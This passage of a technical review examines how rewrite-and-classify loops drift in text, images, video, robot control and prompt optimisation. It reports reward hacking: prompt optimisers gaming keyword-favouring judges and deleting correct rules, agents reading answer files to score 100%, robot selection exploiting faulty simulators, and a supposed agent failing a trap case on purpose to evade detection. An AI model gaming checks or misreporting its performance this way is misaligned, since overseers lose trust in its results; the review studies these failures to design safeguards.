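Most of these chains had no classifier and ran for 15 to 500 rounds, while a product might allow one to five rewrites. A classifier can also end the process early and protect any property it tests. In practice, the first few changes, which may already be large, therefore matter more than the states that long chains settle into. But a classifier can prolong drift, because each new rejection prompts another edit to a text that might otherwise have stopped changing.

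Newer models with careful instructions may preserve content much better. Wu, Xu and colleagues instructed GPT-5.5 to keep every claim, method, result and number in the scientific abstracts it revised. Gemini 3.5 Flash then compared the original, first and tenth versions of ten abstracts. It ranked the tenth version first every time and gave all the versions full marks for technical accuracy. However, the sample is small and no people checked the results. Abstracts are also already formal, so they have less personal voice to lose.

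The effect of rewriting depends partly on its purpose, and claims seem to get stronger when the aim is to impress readers but more cautious when a critical reviewer is involved. *Paper Pilot* (2026) describes a test in which two models were asked to make suitably cautious paragraphs "more polished and compelling". All 45 revisions overstated the evidence, for example by removing qualifiers or adding superlatives. *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (2026) reports the opposite effect in a short loop where a manager model could send a writer model's report back for revision. Revision added about two hedging words per 1,000 words. The writer made small edits and additions but left the substance mostly unchanged.

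Ziegenbein, Stahl and Wachsmuth (2026) ran the closest test of how text drifts when it is repeatedly rewritten and scored by a classifier, in *Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to make online arguments less insulting, emotional or unclear, then applied it repeatedly to 225 arguments. They stopped after 11 rounds, when the share that a classifier labelled appropriate had levelled off.

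| Round | Arguments accepted by the classifier | Similarity to the original argument | Edits that stay close to the sentence they change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.2% | 0.742 | 91.5% |
| 3 | 52.0% | 0.650 | 86.2% |
| 11 | 66.2% | 0.499 | 84.7% |

Most edits changed a sentence only slightly, but together they moved the argument far from the original. A check that compares each draft only with the previous one would miss this.

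Some of the lost similarity was necessary, because an insulting argument has to change to become acceptable. The classifier had also helped train the rewriter, so over-optimisation may have contributed. The researchers seem to have kept rewriting arguments that had already passed, since the acceptance rate fell from 65.3% to 62.7% between rounds 8 and 9. A normal loop would have released those arguments earlier, with less drift.

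People who compared four versions of each of 100 arguments ranked the round 11 version first 82% of the time. But they judged overall quality, and the original writers did not say whether the final version still expressed their views.

### Dialects that classifiers mistake for toxicity

A loop that removes toxic language can affect some writers more than others. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) found that toxicity classifiers flagged tweets in African American English more often. Training or steering a model away from toxic text also harmed its ability to model this dialect more than its ability to model English associated with white speakers. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) traces part of the problem to the training labels, because many annotators didn't know the dialect and misjudged it as toxic.

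Rewriters can be biased toward standard English. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) gave six models the opening "But I ain't doing no dishes". Five preferred to continue it with "I'm going to stay in my room" rather than "Imma stay in my room", although both are valid.

In a loop, these two biases would reinforce each other. The classifier would send harmless messages in the dialect to the rewriter more often, the rewriter would make them more standard, and the classifier would then accept them. An operator who looked only at acceptance rates would conclude that the loop was working. This is an inference, because none of the three studies tested a complete loop. The two older ones tested detoxified models, and the newer one tested preferences between continuations. An operator could test for the problem by comparing false rejections across dialects and asking speakers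 of each dialect to review the rewrites.

Ziegenbein and colleagues warn that automatic rewriting of arguments could become "tone policing" and suppress passionate or culturally specific ways of speaking. They recommend showing each edit to the writer, who can accept or reject it.

### Ways to preserve the original

The most direct way to limit drift is to give the rewriter the original text and all the objections so far in every round, instead of the latest draft. In the ten-detail example, the chance that every detail survives would then stay at 60% however many rounds the loop takes, instead of falling to 21% after three. None of the text experiments above tests this directly, but *ConserveEdit* (2026) reports a similar result for images. Drift stayed flat when the system checked each edit against the source image and accumulated when it checked against the current image. Rewriting from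 the original may bring back a fault that an earlier version had fixed, so every check has to run again.

Limiting each edit to the rejected passage also reduces drift, but fewer drafts may pass the classifier. Ziegenbein and colleagues trained one version of their rewriter only to satisfy the appropriateness classifier. In a single round, 89.8% of its arguments passed, but their similarity to the originals was only 0.326. The main version was also trained to make small, fluent edits that kept the meaning of each sentence. It preserved much more of the original, but only 42.2% of its arguments passed in the first round.

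Mohamed and colleagues checked whether each fact in the new text appeared in the original. This catches invented facts but not omissions. In the apology, "hundreds of passengers missed connections" would pass, even though it drops the exact number, 347. To catch such losses, the system should also check that each fact in the original appears in the rewrite, including exact numbers and words such as "probably".

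Ordinary software can detect some changes in meaning by comparing the numbers, qualifiers and superlatives in the original and the rewrite. In the *Paper Pilot* test, a prompt with rules that tied claims to the evidence greatly reduced the drift, but one model still removed qualifiers 29 times and the other 11 times. A separate software check could reject such revisions or restore the missing qualifiers.

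A cap on edit distance, the number of character changes between two texts, should apply to the total change from the original. If it applies only to each rewrite, many small edits can pass and add up to a large change. Even a cap on the total could allow a rewrite to delete "probably" from the manager's message, because this changes the meaning but only about 6% of the characters.

Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words, reduces accidental errors. When Mohamed and colleagues set it close to zero for translation through French, factual accuracy fell slightly in the first two rounds and then stabilised. At the highest temperature they tried, accuracy kept falling. More restrictive prompts also preserved more facts. But van Nuenen found almost the same pattern of style changes at every temperature, so a lower setting doesn't stop a model from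 consistently replacing "I'm gutted" with "We apologise for the inconvenience".

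## Loops for images, video and robot actions

Suppose the airline asks an image model for a poster of three red suitcases beside a blue desk, and the model draws four. Detecting the extra suitcase requires a model, whereas simple software can count the words in a text reply. The system then has to turn the instruction "remove one suitcase" into an image edit, which may leave the suitcase's shadow behind or change the colour of the desk.

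An image loop can respond to a rejection in three main ways:

| Response | What it keeps | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Regenerate from the same prompt | Only the prompt | The new picture repeats the fault or has a different one |
| Rewrite the prompt and regenerate | The parts of the request that survive the rewrite | The new picture loses details that were right |
| Edit the picture | Most of the picture | The editor misreads the instruction or damages something else |

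The classifier is usually a vision-language model, which takes pictures as well as text and answers in text.

### Editing one fault at a time

Jaiswal, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Refinement Improves Compositional Image Generation*, built a loop that can edit a picture, undo an edit or start again. A generator draws a picture from the prompt. A verifier then answers a yes-or-no question about each requirement. In one example, the prompt asked for a corgi, a tree and three tiny metallic hills in an abstract ink style. The picture passed six of the verifier's seven questions but wasn't abstract. A critic reads the prompt, the picture, the verifier's answers and its own earlier instructions. It writes the next instruction and chooses one of four actions:

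- **Stop:** return the current picture.
- **Continue:** an image editor applies the instruction to the current picture.
- **Backtrack:** the editor applies the instruction to the previous picture instead.
- **Restart:** the generator draws a new picture from scratch.

The loop ends when the critic chooses to stop or the budget of image-model calls runs out.

Backtracking helps when the editor applies an instruction incorrectly. For a prompt about a lively flamingo, the critic generated an instruction to make the bird more animated, and the editor gave the picture a cartoonish style. The critic then returned to the previous picture and generated an instruction to add spread wings and a dancing pose. Restarting suits faults that affect the whole picture. The critic restarted when a picture of a carrot inside a metal bee lacked the cubist style the prompt required.

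The researchers compared the loop with generating the same number of separate pictures and using the verifier to choose the best. In each cell below, the first figure is for separate pictures and the second is for two parallel chains of edits. The first two rows show the percentage of pictures that met every requirement, and the others show scores out of 100.

| Test | Qwen-Image | Nano Banana (Google) | GPT-Image |
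|---|---|---|---|
| One concept | 92.8 → 96.5 | 93.8 → 93.8 | 94.2 → 97.7 |
| Seven concepts | 49.6 → 66.5 | 55.4 → 63.7 | 51.3 → 61.9 |
| Position in three dimensions | 63.1 → 76.9 | 81.2 → 89.1 | 83.9 → 89.6 |
| Colour | 92.6 → 92.6 | 89.8 → 92.1 | 91.6 → 91.1 |
| Texture | 96.2 → 95.8 | 95.0 → 94.8 | 92.5 → 92.3 |

The loop helped most with prompts that combined many concepts and with positioning objects. It made almost no difference to texture and little to colour, where the models already scored about 90 or more. The budgets were equal only in calls to the image models, and the loop also made calls to the critic.

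Editing also did better with fewer calls on a sample of prompts with five to seven concepts. Qwen-Image succeeded on 32.3% of them with one picture, 52.1% with the best of 16 separate pictures and 60.0% with a single chain of eight calls. If all the prompts had been equally hard, 16 pictures would almost always have included a correct one (1 - 0.677^16 = 99.8%). The model must therefore have failed repeatedly on the same prompts, or the verifier must have missed correct pictures. An editor can add missing concepts one at a time instead of having to get them all right at once. With 16 calls, two chains of eight did about as well as one chain of 16 (69.6% and 69.2%).

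Most of the benefit came from ordinary edits, since removing both backtracking and restarting lowered the success rate only from 69.7% to 67.3%. The choice of critic mattered somewhat more, with success rates ranging from 66.3% for a Qwen model to 74.0% for Gemini Pro. But Gemini 2.5 Pro was also the final evaluator on this benchmark, so the highest figure may partly reflect the use of the same model as both critic and evaluator.

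In the main experiments, the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash guided the loop and took no part in the final evaluation. The two Gemini models may still share errors, so the comparison by people is important. Three people judged each of 150 pairs of pictures and preferred the loop's picture 58.7% of the time. This is close to the 59% expected from the automatic results if people always prefer a correct picture to a faulty one and otherwise split evenly. Under that assumption, the preference rate is 50% plus half the difference in success rates, and the difference was about 19 percentage points for this mix of prompts.

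The loop failed when the verifier missed an error, such as a giraffe that should have been heart-shaped, and when the editor could not carry out a clear instruction, such as adding a carrot in front of a pine tree. Better feedback would help only with the first kind of failure.

### Checking what should stay the same

An edit that fixes the requested fault can still damage the rest of the picture. Jaiswal and colleagues tested for this with a task in which a model removes the objects in a scene one by one. After each edit, the critic compared the pictures from before and after to check that the right object was gone and nothing else had changed. In one scene, the editor removed a small ladder but left its shadow, so the next instruction mentioned both the ladder and its shadow. In another, the critic detected that a person in the background looked different.

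People judged that the loop completed 43 of 56 scenes without an error at any step, compared with 36 when the system picked the best of four separate edits at each step. A critic that saw only the new picture could not have done this check.

### Visual judges that accept too much

When a picture is drawn by code, the loop can edit the picture by changing the code. *Imperfect Visual Verification for Code Edition* studied this kind of editing in TikZ, a language for drawing diagrams in scientific documents. A typical task might be to remove a shark's teeth. The model has to find the lines of code that draw the teeth, and may delete the fins by mistake.

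The researchers used 100 such edits and 20 combinations of generator and verifier. Each combination attempted every edit three times, with up to five rounds per attempt. Eight people rated the resulting drawings on a scale from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as perfect. Gemini 3 Flash and a smaller Qwen model served as generators and judges. The table covers the simple verifiers, which saw the code, the pictures or both, at the score thresholds that gave the best balance between the two measures:

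| Judge and generator | Share of accepted drawings that were perfect | Share of perfect drawings that the judge accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini judging Gemini | 68% to 76% | 82% to 97% |
| Gemini judging Qwen | 53% to 69% | 86% to 94% |
| Qwen judging Qwen | 28% to 32% | 78% to 95% |

The judges recognised most perfect drawings but also accepted many faulty ones. The first column depends on the generator as well as the judge, because a better generator produces fewer faulty drawings for the judge to accept. Only 20 to 24 of Qwen's 100 first drafts were perfect, and Qwen's verdicts on its own drawings were therefore little better than accepting everything. Accepting all of Gemini's drawings would have given about 60% in that column, which implies that Gemini accepted roughly 40% to 65% of its own faulty drawings.

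The researchers asked for scores from 0 to 100 because the models gave perfect scores more readily on a scale from 0 to 1.

How much feedback helped depended on the generator. With informative feedback from Gemini, Qwen produced 33 to 36 perfect drawings. When the verifier only repeated that the edit had not been applied, Qwen still improved, but produced no more than 30. Gemini began with about 75 perfect drawings, and its own feedback added very few. The repeated rejection made Gemini's results worse, because it had to keep changing drawings that were already right.

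Gemini produced 85 perfect drawings, its best result, with a verifier that gave a score but no written feedback. This verifier stopped the loop when a drawing closely resembled one that people had already rated as perfect. The result shows that accurate stopping helps, but a deployed system couldn't use this verifier because it wouldn't have a perfect drawing to compare against.

Stronger generators also made faults that were harder to see. Gemini's scores matched human ratings much less closely for its own drawings than for Qwen's. Showing the judge both the code and the picture gave the closest match for Qwen's drawings, but showing only the picture worked slightly better for Gemini's.

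A close reading of 138 revisions found two further problems. Some feedback criticised the diagram but ignored the requested change. The generator, usually Qwen, also made edits with no useful effect, such as adding comments to the code or shifting the whole picture. A loop that stops only when the code is unchanged would keep running after these edits, so the software should also compare the pictures, after correcting for any shift.

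### A detector that does the counting

If a judge cannot detect a certain kind of fault, a specialised tool may help. Vision-language models count badly in crowded pictures, so *CountLoop* (Mondal, Nag and colleagues, 2025) counts objects with an object detector, a model trained to find and mark each one.

The system handles prompts for up to 200 objects. A planning model assigns each object a position and size, and an image model draws the scene from that layout. A detector then counts the objects, and another model scores the picture's appearance. A critic turns these results into feedback, and a language model uses it to revise the layout, for instance by adding missing objects or separating ones that overlap. For most prompts, the loop finishes within three rounds.

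The researchers tested 200 prompts that each asked for 30 to 200 objects of one kind:

| Version | Average error in the number of objects |
|---|---|
| Layout and drawing, no loop | 11.27 |
| Best of three fresh attempts | 10.90 |
| Loop with only a vision-language critic | 29.59 |
| Loop with a detector | 9.27 |
| Loop with a detector and an appearance score | 7.59 |

A loop with a detector clearly helped, while fresh attempts hardly did. Using the critic without a detector more than doubled the error compared with no loop, presumably because the critic's wrong counts led to harmful layout changes.

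Good feedback also did not help when the image model could not follow it. The full system draws objects one at a time to keep them separate. When this technique was removed, the average error was 14.98 with or without the loop.

A different detector from the one in the loop measured these errors, so the gains are less likely to have come from exploiting one detector's mistakes. But only 20% of the pictures had exactly the right number of objects. This rose to 29% with a better detector in the loop, though that detector also checked the exact counts. The average error, which the separate detector measured, fell from 7.59 to 5.33, so at least part of the improvement was probably real.

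Specialised tools don't always help. In the TikZ study, a verifier that combined tools for checking colour, size, position and other properties did no better than the simple verifiers. A detector suits counting because the task is narrow, but requests to change a diagram vary so much that a fixed set of tools will miss some.

### Rewriting the prompt without losing the request

Many commercial image models accept only a prompt, so the prompt may be the only thing a loop can change. *MAESTRO* (Wan, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) breaks the user's request into yes-or-no questions. When a picture fails a question, a model explains why and rewrites the prompt to fix the fault. A second rewriter suggests general improvements.

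Every rewrite produces an entirely new picture, which may be worse than the last. The system therefore keeps the best picture so far and has a judge compare each new one with it. The judge compares the pair six times, with each picture shown first three times, to cancel out any preference for the first or second position. The loop ends after a fixed number of pictures or after several rounds in a row without improvement.

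Prompts can drift in the same way as rewritten text. One user asked for a studio close-up of an antique book with gold lettering, and the first automatic rewrite added a mahogany table, floating dust and a bookshelf in the background. The rewriter may also correct unusual requests, such as square apples, as if they were mistakes. Wan and colleagues therefore check every new prompt against the original questions and restore whatever it has lost. For the book, one question is whether the background is uncluttered and consistent with a studio.

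On one set of difficult prompts, an automatic score for how well pictures matched the request rose from 0.826 with the original prompt to 0.855 after one rewrite and 0.921 with the full system. The check on the user's intent raised this score but hardly changed how often a judge preferred the pictures to those from the original prompt. The judge was a newer Gemini model than the one in the loop.

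The researchers kept only prompts for which each of eight pictures generated from the original wording failed at least one question. This makes resampling look worse than it would on ordinary requests, where one of the eight pictures might have been good enough.

### Safer pictures and the cost of extra rounds

A prompt can look harmless and still produce a harmful picture, so a safety check that reads only the prompt will miss some cases. Jeon, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Prompt Refinement for Safer Text-to-Image Generation*, trained a vision-language model to look at the original prompt and the latest picture, then either keep the picture or write a safer prompt. They tested it on prompts likely to produce violent, sexual or otherwise inappropriate pictures.

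With an old version of the image model Stable Diffusion, 49% of pictures were inappropriate without any rewriting. An earlier method that rewrote the prompt once, without looking at a picture, reduced this to 24%. The loop did better:

| Size of rewriter and maximum rounds | Inappropriate pictures | Match with the prompt | Share of cases where it chose to keep the picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters, 1 round | 18% | 0.233 | 8% |
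| 3 billion parameters, 3 rounds | 13% | 0.212 | 15% |
| 7 billion parameters, 1 round | 19% | 0.245 | 37% |
| 7 billion parameters, 3 rounds | 16% | 0.239 | 89% |

The first rewrite brought most of the improvement. Some loss of similarity to the prompt is unavoidable when the prompt describes something harmful. But the small rewriter seldom stopped rewriting, even though the classifiers labelled most pictures acceptable after one round, so it must have rewritten many prompts that needed no further change. The larger rewriter stopped far more often and stayed closer to the original prompt, but slightly more of its pictures were inappropriate.

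The pictures matched the prompt less well as the number of rounds increased, even though the rewriter received the original prompt in each round instead of its own latest version. Starting from the original should limit drift, but it does not help if the rewriter removes a different part of the prompt in response to each new picture.

One of the two classifiers that counted inappropriate images had also supplied the training reward, so some of the gain may be due to over-optimisation. Jeon and colleagues also ran a different safety classifier as a check.

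### Video and chains of pictures and captions

*VISTA* (2025) applies self-improvement to video, using an agent that improves its output at generation time. Video makes the judge's task harder because a fault may be visible only briefly or only as a change between frames. If the judge looks at every fifteenth frame and a suitcase disappears for six frames, the judge has only a 40% chance of seeing a frame without it. Checking more frames finds more faults but adds computation to every round.

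A loop also needs to retain the user's original request. In *Learning How To Ask* (2024), one model drew a picture from the prompt "a happy day", another described the picture, and the description became the next prompt. The pictures changed from a wedding photoshoot to a walk in a garden. Both fit the original prompt, so a classifier that tested only for a happy day would have accepted both. A picture contains more detail than its prompt, so the image model has to add some, and any added details that appear in the caption become requirements for the next picture.

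Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025), in *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, ran such chains for 100 rounds. They ran each of 100 varied prompts at seven levels of randomness, which gave 700 chains. No classifier accepted or rejected the outputs. One chain began with a prime minister studying papers about a peace deal, moved to people reading in a library, and ended with a luxurious red room.

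Many other chains ended with similarly generic scenes, such as lighthouses in storms, cathedral interiors and cities at night. The researchers sorted the final captions into 12 groups, but this number is only a rough summary. The sorting method always produces groups, and it produced 14 to 20 when they analysed each level of randomness separately. The repeated scenes are still easy to see in the pictures.

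More randomness made each step larger but did not prevent the convergence. In further tests with 16 pairs of models, the choice of captioning model accounted for 13.6% of the variation in how much the content changed per step, while the choice of image model accounted for 0.2%. To limit drift, a designer should therefore first check what the captions leave out.

The size of each change levelled off after about 20 rounds, but a chain can move far from its starting point through small changes. *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models* (2026) reports that consecutive pictures in its chains were similar from the second round onward. As with text, only a comparison with the original request would reveal the drift. A settled chain can also change again. In runs of up to 1,000 rounds, some chains suddenly switched to another generic scene several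 hundred rounds later, according to Scimex's *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them, AIs veer*.

### Choosing a robot's next movement

If a classifier wrongly accepts an unsafe movement, the robot can hurt someone immediately, and the movement cannot be undone. Robots also make many decisions in a single task. If a robot chooses 40 movements per task and its classifier accepts an unsafe movement in 1 of every 500 choices, about 8% of tasks will include at least one unsafe movement (1 - 0.998^40).

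*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests a system that proposes up to 75 short robot movements, scores each one and carries out the best. A model generates the proposals from camera images and a written instruction. A simulator predicts what each movement would do over the next five time steps. Half of the score reflects safety, such as not touching a simulated human hand, and half reflects progress on the task. The system has no rewriter. After each movement, it observes the scene and draws new proposals.

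All the experiments ran in simulation, with 60 tasks and ten attempts at each. The researchers could therefore put deliberate errors into the simulator that did the scoring. In one version, its object positions were wrong, typically by about 10 centimetres in each direction. In the others, its simulated robot arm responded too weakly or too strongly to commands.

| Selection | Completed safely | Broke a safety rule |
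|---|---|---|
| One proposal, no selection | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| Best of 75, accurate simulator | 49.8% | 4.5% |
| Best of 75, average of the three faulty simulators | 47.0% | 9.1% |

Across all the tasks, selection still helped a little when the scores were faulty, but most of the safety benefit disappeared. On some tasks, more proposals made the results worse. In one group of tasks near people, raising the number of proposals from 30 to 75 reduced safe completion from 82% to 70% and increased violations from 10% to 18%. The researchers chose this group after seeing the results, so it shows that such a decline can happen but not how often. The decline remained when they ran more attempts. But the predicted score also fell in this group, so this is not a clear case of behaviour getting worse while the score rises.

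A task with a frying pan shows over-optimisation more clearly. As the number of proposals rose from 5 to 75, the average predicted score of the chosen movement rose from 0.119 to 0.196, while its accurate score fell from just above zero to just below it. The robot almost never completed the task, although it always did with an accurate simulator and enough proposals.

### Unsafe movements that look safe

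A system can choose an unsafe movement because it gives progress more weight than safety, or because it fails to predict the danger. Banning all movements with a predicted violation would prevent only the first kind of mistake. As the number of proposals increased from 5 to 75, unsafe choices that the simulator had predicted to be safe rose from 17 to 50 with one faulty model of the arm and from 16 to 42 with the other.

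When the researchers applied the strict rule to saved decisions with errors in object positions, the number of missed dangers rose from 95 with five proposals to 161 with 75. In 268 decisions, none of the five proposals appeared safe under the rule, and the researchers left these decisions out of the count. With 75 proposals, at least one always appeared safe. Some of the extra missed dangers may therefore have come from difficult situations in which the robot would have done nothing with only five proposals. Doing nothing is the natural fallback, but the researchers did not test whether it would have been safe, and stopping does not remove the danger if the robot's arm is already against someone's hand.

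Soft selection, which doesn't always take the highest score, reduced the harm in some cases. All these results are for 75 proposals:

| Error in the simulator | Safe completion, highest score | Safe completion, soft selection | Violations, highest score | Violations, soft selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm responds too weakly | 48.7% | 53.0% | 7.8% | 5.2% |
| Arm responds too strongly | 47.8% | 52.2% | 9.5% | 7.2% |
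| Wrong object positions | 44.5% | 45.8% | 9.8% | 8.2% |

These results come from the best of the four settings that the researchers tried for each error, measured on the same tasks, so they are probably somewhat optimistic. No setting worked best in every case. With errors in the arm's response, soft selection completed slightly more tasks safely than always taking the option that the accurate simulator scored highest. The difference could be due to chance, but a real advantage is also plausible because the accurate simulator looks only five steps ahead, so its score is only a proxy for finishing the whole task safely.

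Khattar and colleagues also changed the balance between safety and progress in the score, using saved decisions to find the weights that gave the best accurate scores. On tasks near people, the new weights raised safe completions under soft selection from 34 to 43 out of 50. Across a wider set of tasks, they helped slightly when the simulated arm responded too strongly and made results worse when it responded too weakly. When object positions contained errors, the method gave the safety score a weight of zero. Safe completion rose from 45.5% to 47.7%, but violations also rose, from 8.5% to 9.2%.

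## When the classifier's verdicts shape later prompts, data and training

If a loop uses a verdict only to decide what happens to one draft, a wrong verdict affects one output. But if a company also saves its verdicts and uses them to improve the system, it creates a second, slower loop in which a single error can affect every later output.

Suppose the airline's judge wrongly accepts replies that promise to "cover" hotel bills. At first, each mistake reaches one customer. The airline then runs an optimiser that repeatedly edits the chatbot's system prompt (the standing instructions that accompany every request) and keeps the edits that raise the acceptance rate. If one of those edits tells the chatbot to offer to cover hotel bills, every customer with a hotel bill may receive the promise.

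| Use of the verdicts | What a wrong verdict can change | How to undo the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Editing the system prompt | The instructions for every later request | Restore the old prompt |
| Selecting training data | The examples that a later model imitates | Remove the examples and train again |
| Rewarding a model during training | The model's weights | Go back to an earlier version of the model |

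### Prompts that an optimiser edits

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* is a field report on several months of running prompt optimisers. Nine of its ten sets of test cases involved legal and commercial documents, and the tenth involved rating the quality of code in 54 directories. Most sets had fewer than 20 cases, all the models came from one family, and each result came from a single run. The incidents it describes therefore show what can go wrong, but not how often it does.

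In an early prototype, the optimiser edited the prompt of a judge that scored code from 1 to 5, to bring its scores closer to reference ratings. One edit replaced the scoring rubric with a placeholder. The judge then returned prose without any scores, and the software that read its output filled in a 3 for each missing score. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points because a constant 3 was closer to the reference ratings than the judge's scattered 4s and 5s. The system chose the broken prompt as the best one, and only a human review caught the mistake. Treating missing scores as failures would have prevented it.

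Another incident began with a program that converted contract reviewers' feedback into labels by looking for a particular piece of text. When the text was missing, the program labelled the clause compliant, even if the reviewer's comment described a violation. One agreement that lacked mandatory tax clauses was mislabelled this way. The AI agent under test correctly reported the missing clauses, but the judge marked this as an error because it contradicted the label. The optimiser then deleted the tax rules from the agent's prompt, although they were correct and the agent needed them for other contracts too. In a one-time test, the wrong label would only have lowered the agent's score by one point.

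The optimiser also exploited a judge that compared the agent's explanations with a reviewer's written reasons. The judge favoured certain keywords, so the optimiser added a fixed introduction full of them to every explanation. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent was no more precise at finding defects.

In early runs, agents could also open files that contained the correct answers. On a set of 47 contract cases, they scored 100% with access to files and 68.1% without it. On six sets, they scored 100% with access and between 35.3% and 88.9% without it. An optimiser that relied on the scores with access could not have distinguished a good prompt from a bad one.

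### Six versions of one judge

Wahi also tried to improve the code judge by revising its prompt:

| Round | Change to the judge's prompt | Scores that matched the reference exactly | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original rubric | 46.3% | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions of the scores | 44.4% | 0.69 |
| 3 | Score limits for memory leaks in server code | 46.3% | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step verification | 44.4% | 0.65 |
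| 5 | Score limits for similar leaks in user interfaces | 42.6% | 0.72 |
| 6 | Reasons before the score | 51.9% | 0.57 |

Only the last change raised exact agreement above its starting level. Putting the reasons before the score lets them influence the score, rather than only justify one the model has already chosen.

The gain from 42.6% to 51.9% looks large partly because it is measured from round 5, the worst round. Compared with the original rubric, the final judge matched three more directories out of 54. Nobody tested the new order with the original rubric, so its effect there is unknown. People also scored only 15 of the directories, and a model tuned to match their ratings labelled the other 39. Still, the change requires little extra computation, and the average error also fell.

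The judge did much better on the 15 directories Wahi used for tuning, matching 80% of the labels. If those 15 are among the 54, the final judge matched 12 of them and only 16 of the other 39 (41%). Wahi attributes the drop to overfitting, meaning the prompt fit the tuning examples too closely. But if the 15 were also the ones people had scored, some of the drop may come from the switch to a model's labels.

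### Checks that outrank the judge

Wahi's later system keeps the language model judge but gives fixed rules the final say. One model diagnoses failures, another proposes an edit, and a third, the auditor, reviews it. None of them can change the prompt directly. Before the auditor sees an edit, ordinary software checks that it:

- adds no more than one example and, in most cases, changes no more than two instructions
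- does not tell the agent to open files, search the web or run commands
- leaves the prompt readable by the software and its required output format unchanged.

The auditor cannot overrule a rejection by these checks. The software applies an edit that passes both stages, reruns the test cases and restores the old prompt if the pass rate falls. In one run with 100 test cases, proposing and reviewing an edit used about 15,000 tokens, while running the tests used about 45 million. Rejecting a bad edit before testing it therefore saves money.

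Over about 50 rounds, Wahi recorded 13 rejections or reversals. Six involved edits that the auditor had approved but that made results worse, including one that cut a pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. The auditor reads the edit but has no information about its effect, so running the tests was essential. The 13 also include the broken rubric, which the same paper reports only a person caught, so the total slightly overstates what the automatic checks caught.

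The system also sets aside some test cases at the start as a frozen holdout. The models that propose edits never see these cases, and the software reports only the overall pass rate. If results improve on the visible cases but not on the hidden ones, the edits probably don't generalize. On the largest set, the pass rate rose by 11.1 percentage points on 81 visible cases and by 10.5 points on 19 hidden ones. Wahi considers this good evidence that the edits generalize, but the gain on the hidden cases is only two cases. Most of the other holdouts had four to eight cases, enough to detect only a severe decline.

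A frozen holdout also fails to detect an exploit that works on every case. The introduction full of favoured keywords would have raised the score on hidden cases too, because the same judge scored them. Detecting it requires a separate measure, such as whether the agent found the right defects.

The third safeguard is to include test cases that agents can pass only if they have seen the answers, and to investigate any perfect score. Wahi adopted it after one contract test mistakenly required the agent to report an ordinary full stop as a serious violation. Some agents passed, which showed that they had seen the answers. The optimiser should not receive these cases as failures to fix, because it might add a rule that treats full stops as violations.

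An agent could still avoid detection by deliberately failing the unpassable case, though Wahi has not seen this happen. When the auditor rejects an edit, the optimiser may also revise it up to three times with the earlier objections in its prompt, so the last version may satisfy the auditor without being a better edit. Wahi does not report whether the full system improves agents more than a simpler optimiser would.

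### Choosing and rewriting training data

Companies can also train models on outputs that a classifier has accepted. Bai and colleagues used rewritten answers in this way for *Constitutional AI*. Filtering means people don't have to write every example, but the next model is trained to imitate any output the classifier wrongly accepts.

A filter also changes which subjects the training data covers. The classifier from the retry example accepted 86.5% of drafts on easy prompts and 27% on hard ones. If the company starts with equal numbers of both and generates one draft per prompt, hard prompts supply only 24% of the accepted examples, and 7.9% of all accepted examples are bad. With up to five drafts per prompt, hard prompts supply 44%, but the bad share rises to 13.7%. The company can therefore reduce the imbalance by retrying, but it then needs a better classifier or human checks on the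 hard examples.

Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, used a judge to prepare a much larger set of training data. Developers usually teach a model its values after it has learned from a large collection of ordinary text. The researchers instead inserted short reflections on values into 51.4 million documents in that collection. A language model wrote the reflections, and a judge helped the researchers choose that model and its prompt:

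1. Six of the researchers reviewed 83 sample reflections, some of them more than once, for a total of 120 reviews.
2. The researchers and an AI agent revised the judge's prompt about 50 times to bring its verdicts closer to the reviews.
3. They froze the judge, making no further changes to it.
4. An AI agent revised the prompt for each candidate generator, up to about ten times, to improve its scores from the frozen judge.
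5. Four generators wrote reflections for the same 5,000 documents, and the judge accepted between 88.8% and 95.4% of them. The generator with the highest rate then wrote the reflections for the full collection.

The judge gave each reflection four scores from 1 to 5. A reflection passed if its average was at least 4 and no score was 2 or below. The second condition prevents high scores from offsetting a serious fault, which the overall threshold in the RAIL Guard study could allow.

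Freezing the judge makes scores comparable, since a higher score cannot come from a more lenient judge prompt, but it gives the optimiser a fixed set of errors to exploit. After tuning, the judge agreed with the human reviewers on about 80% of verdicts. Its Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, had risen from 0.37 to 0.55. These final figures imply that chance alone would have produced agreement in about 56% of cases.

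The judge is therefore a weak basis for choosing between the two best generators, whose acceptance rates differed by only two percentage points. Its verdicts had also guided revisions to their prompts. Using 5,000 documents beyond the reviewed samples reduced the chance that a prompt would win by fitting a few examples, but a prompt could still have won by exploiting the judge. A blind human comparison of the finalists' reflections would have been a better test. Even so, models that learned from the reflections followed the intended values more closely and were harder to manipulate into giving harmful answers.

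The effect of a classifier's errors depends on how developers use its verdicts. Minder and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 to check 975 documents that a separate classifier had given its highest harm score. Claude confirmed only 2.7% as severely harmful and rated 61% as benign. Typical false alarms included safety data sheets and computer code. In the main method, a false alarm only adds a reflection to a harmless document. The researchers also trained a comparison model that learned nothing from the flagged documents, so each false alarm removed harmless material from its training. The check did not include documents below the harm threshold, so it doesn't show how many harmful documents the classifier missed.

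### What survives over several generations

When models learn from text that earlier models wrote, small losses can accumulate. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (Riis, 2026) analyses this process with simple models that predict each word from the few words before it. Each model learns from a collection of text and generates new text, which becomes the training data for the next model.

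Rare words can disappear even if no filter removes them. If a word makes up a share p of the text and the model draws M words independently, then:

```
chance that the word disappears = (1 - p)^M
```

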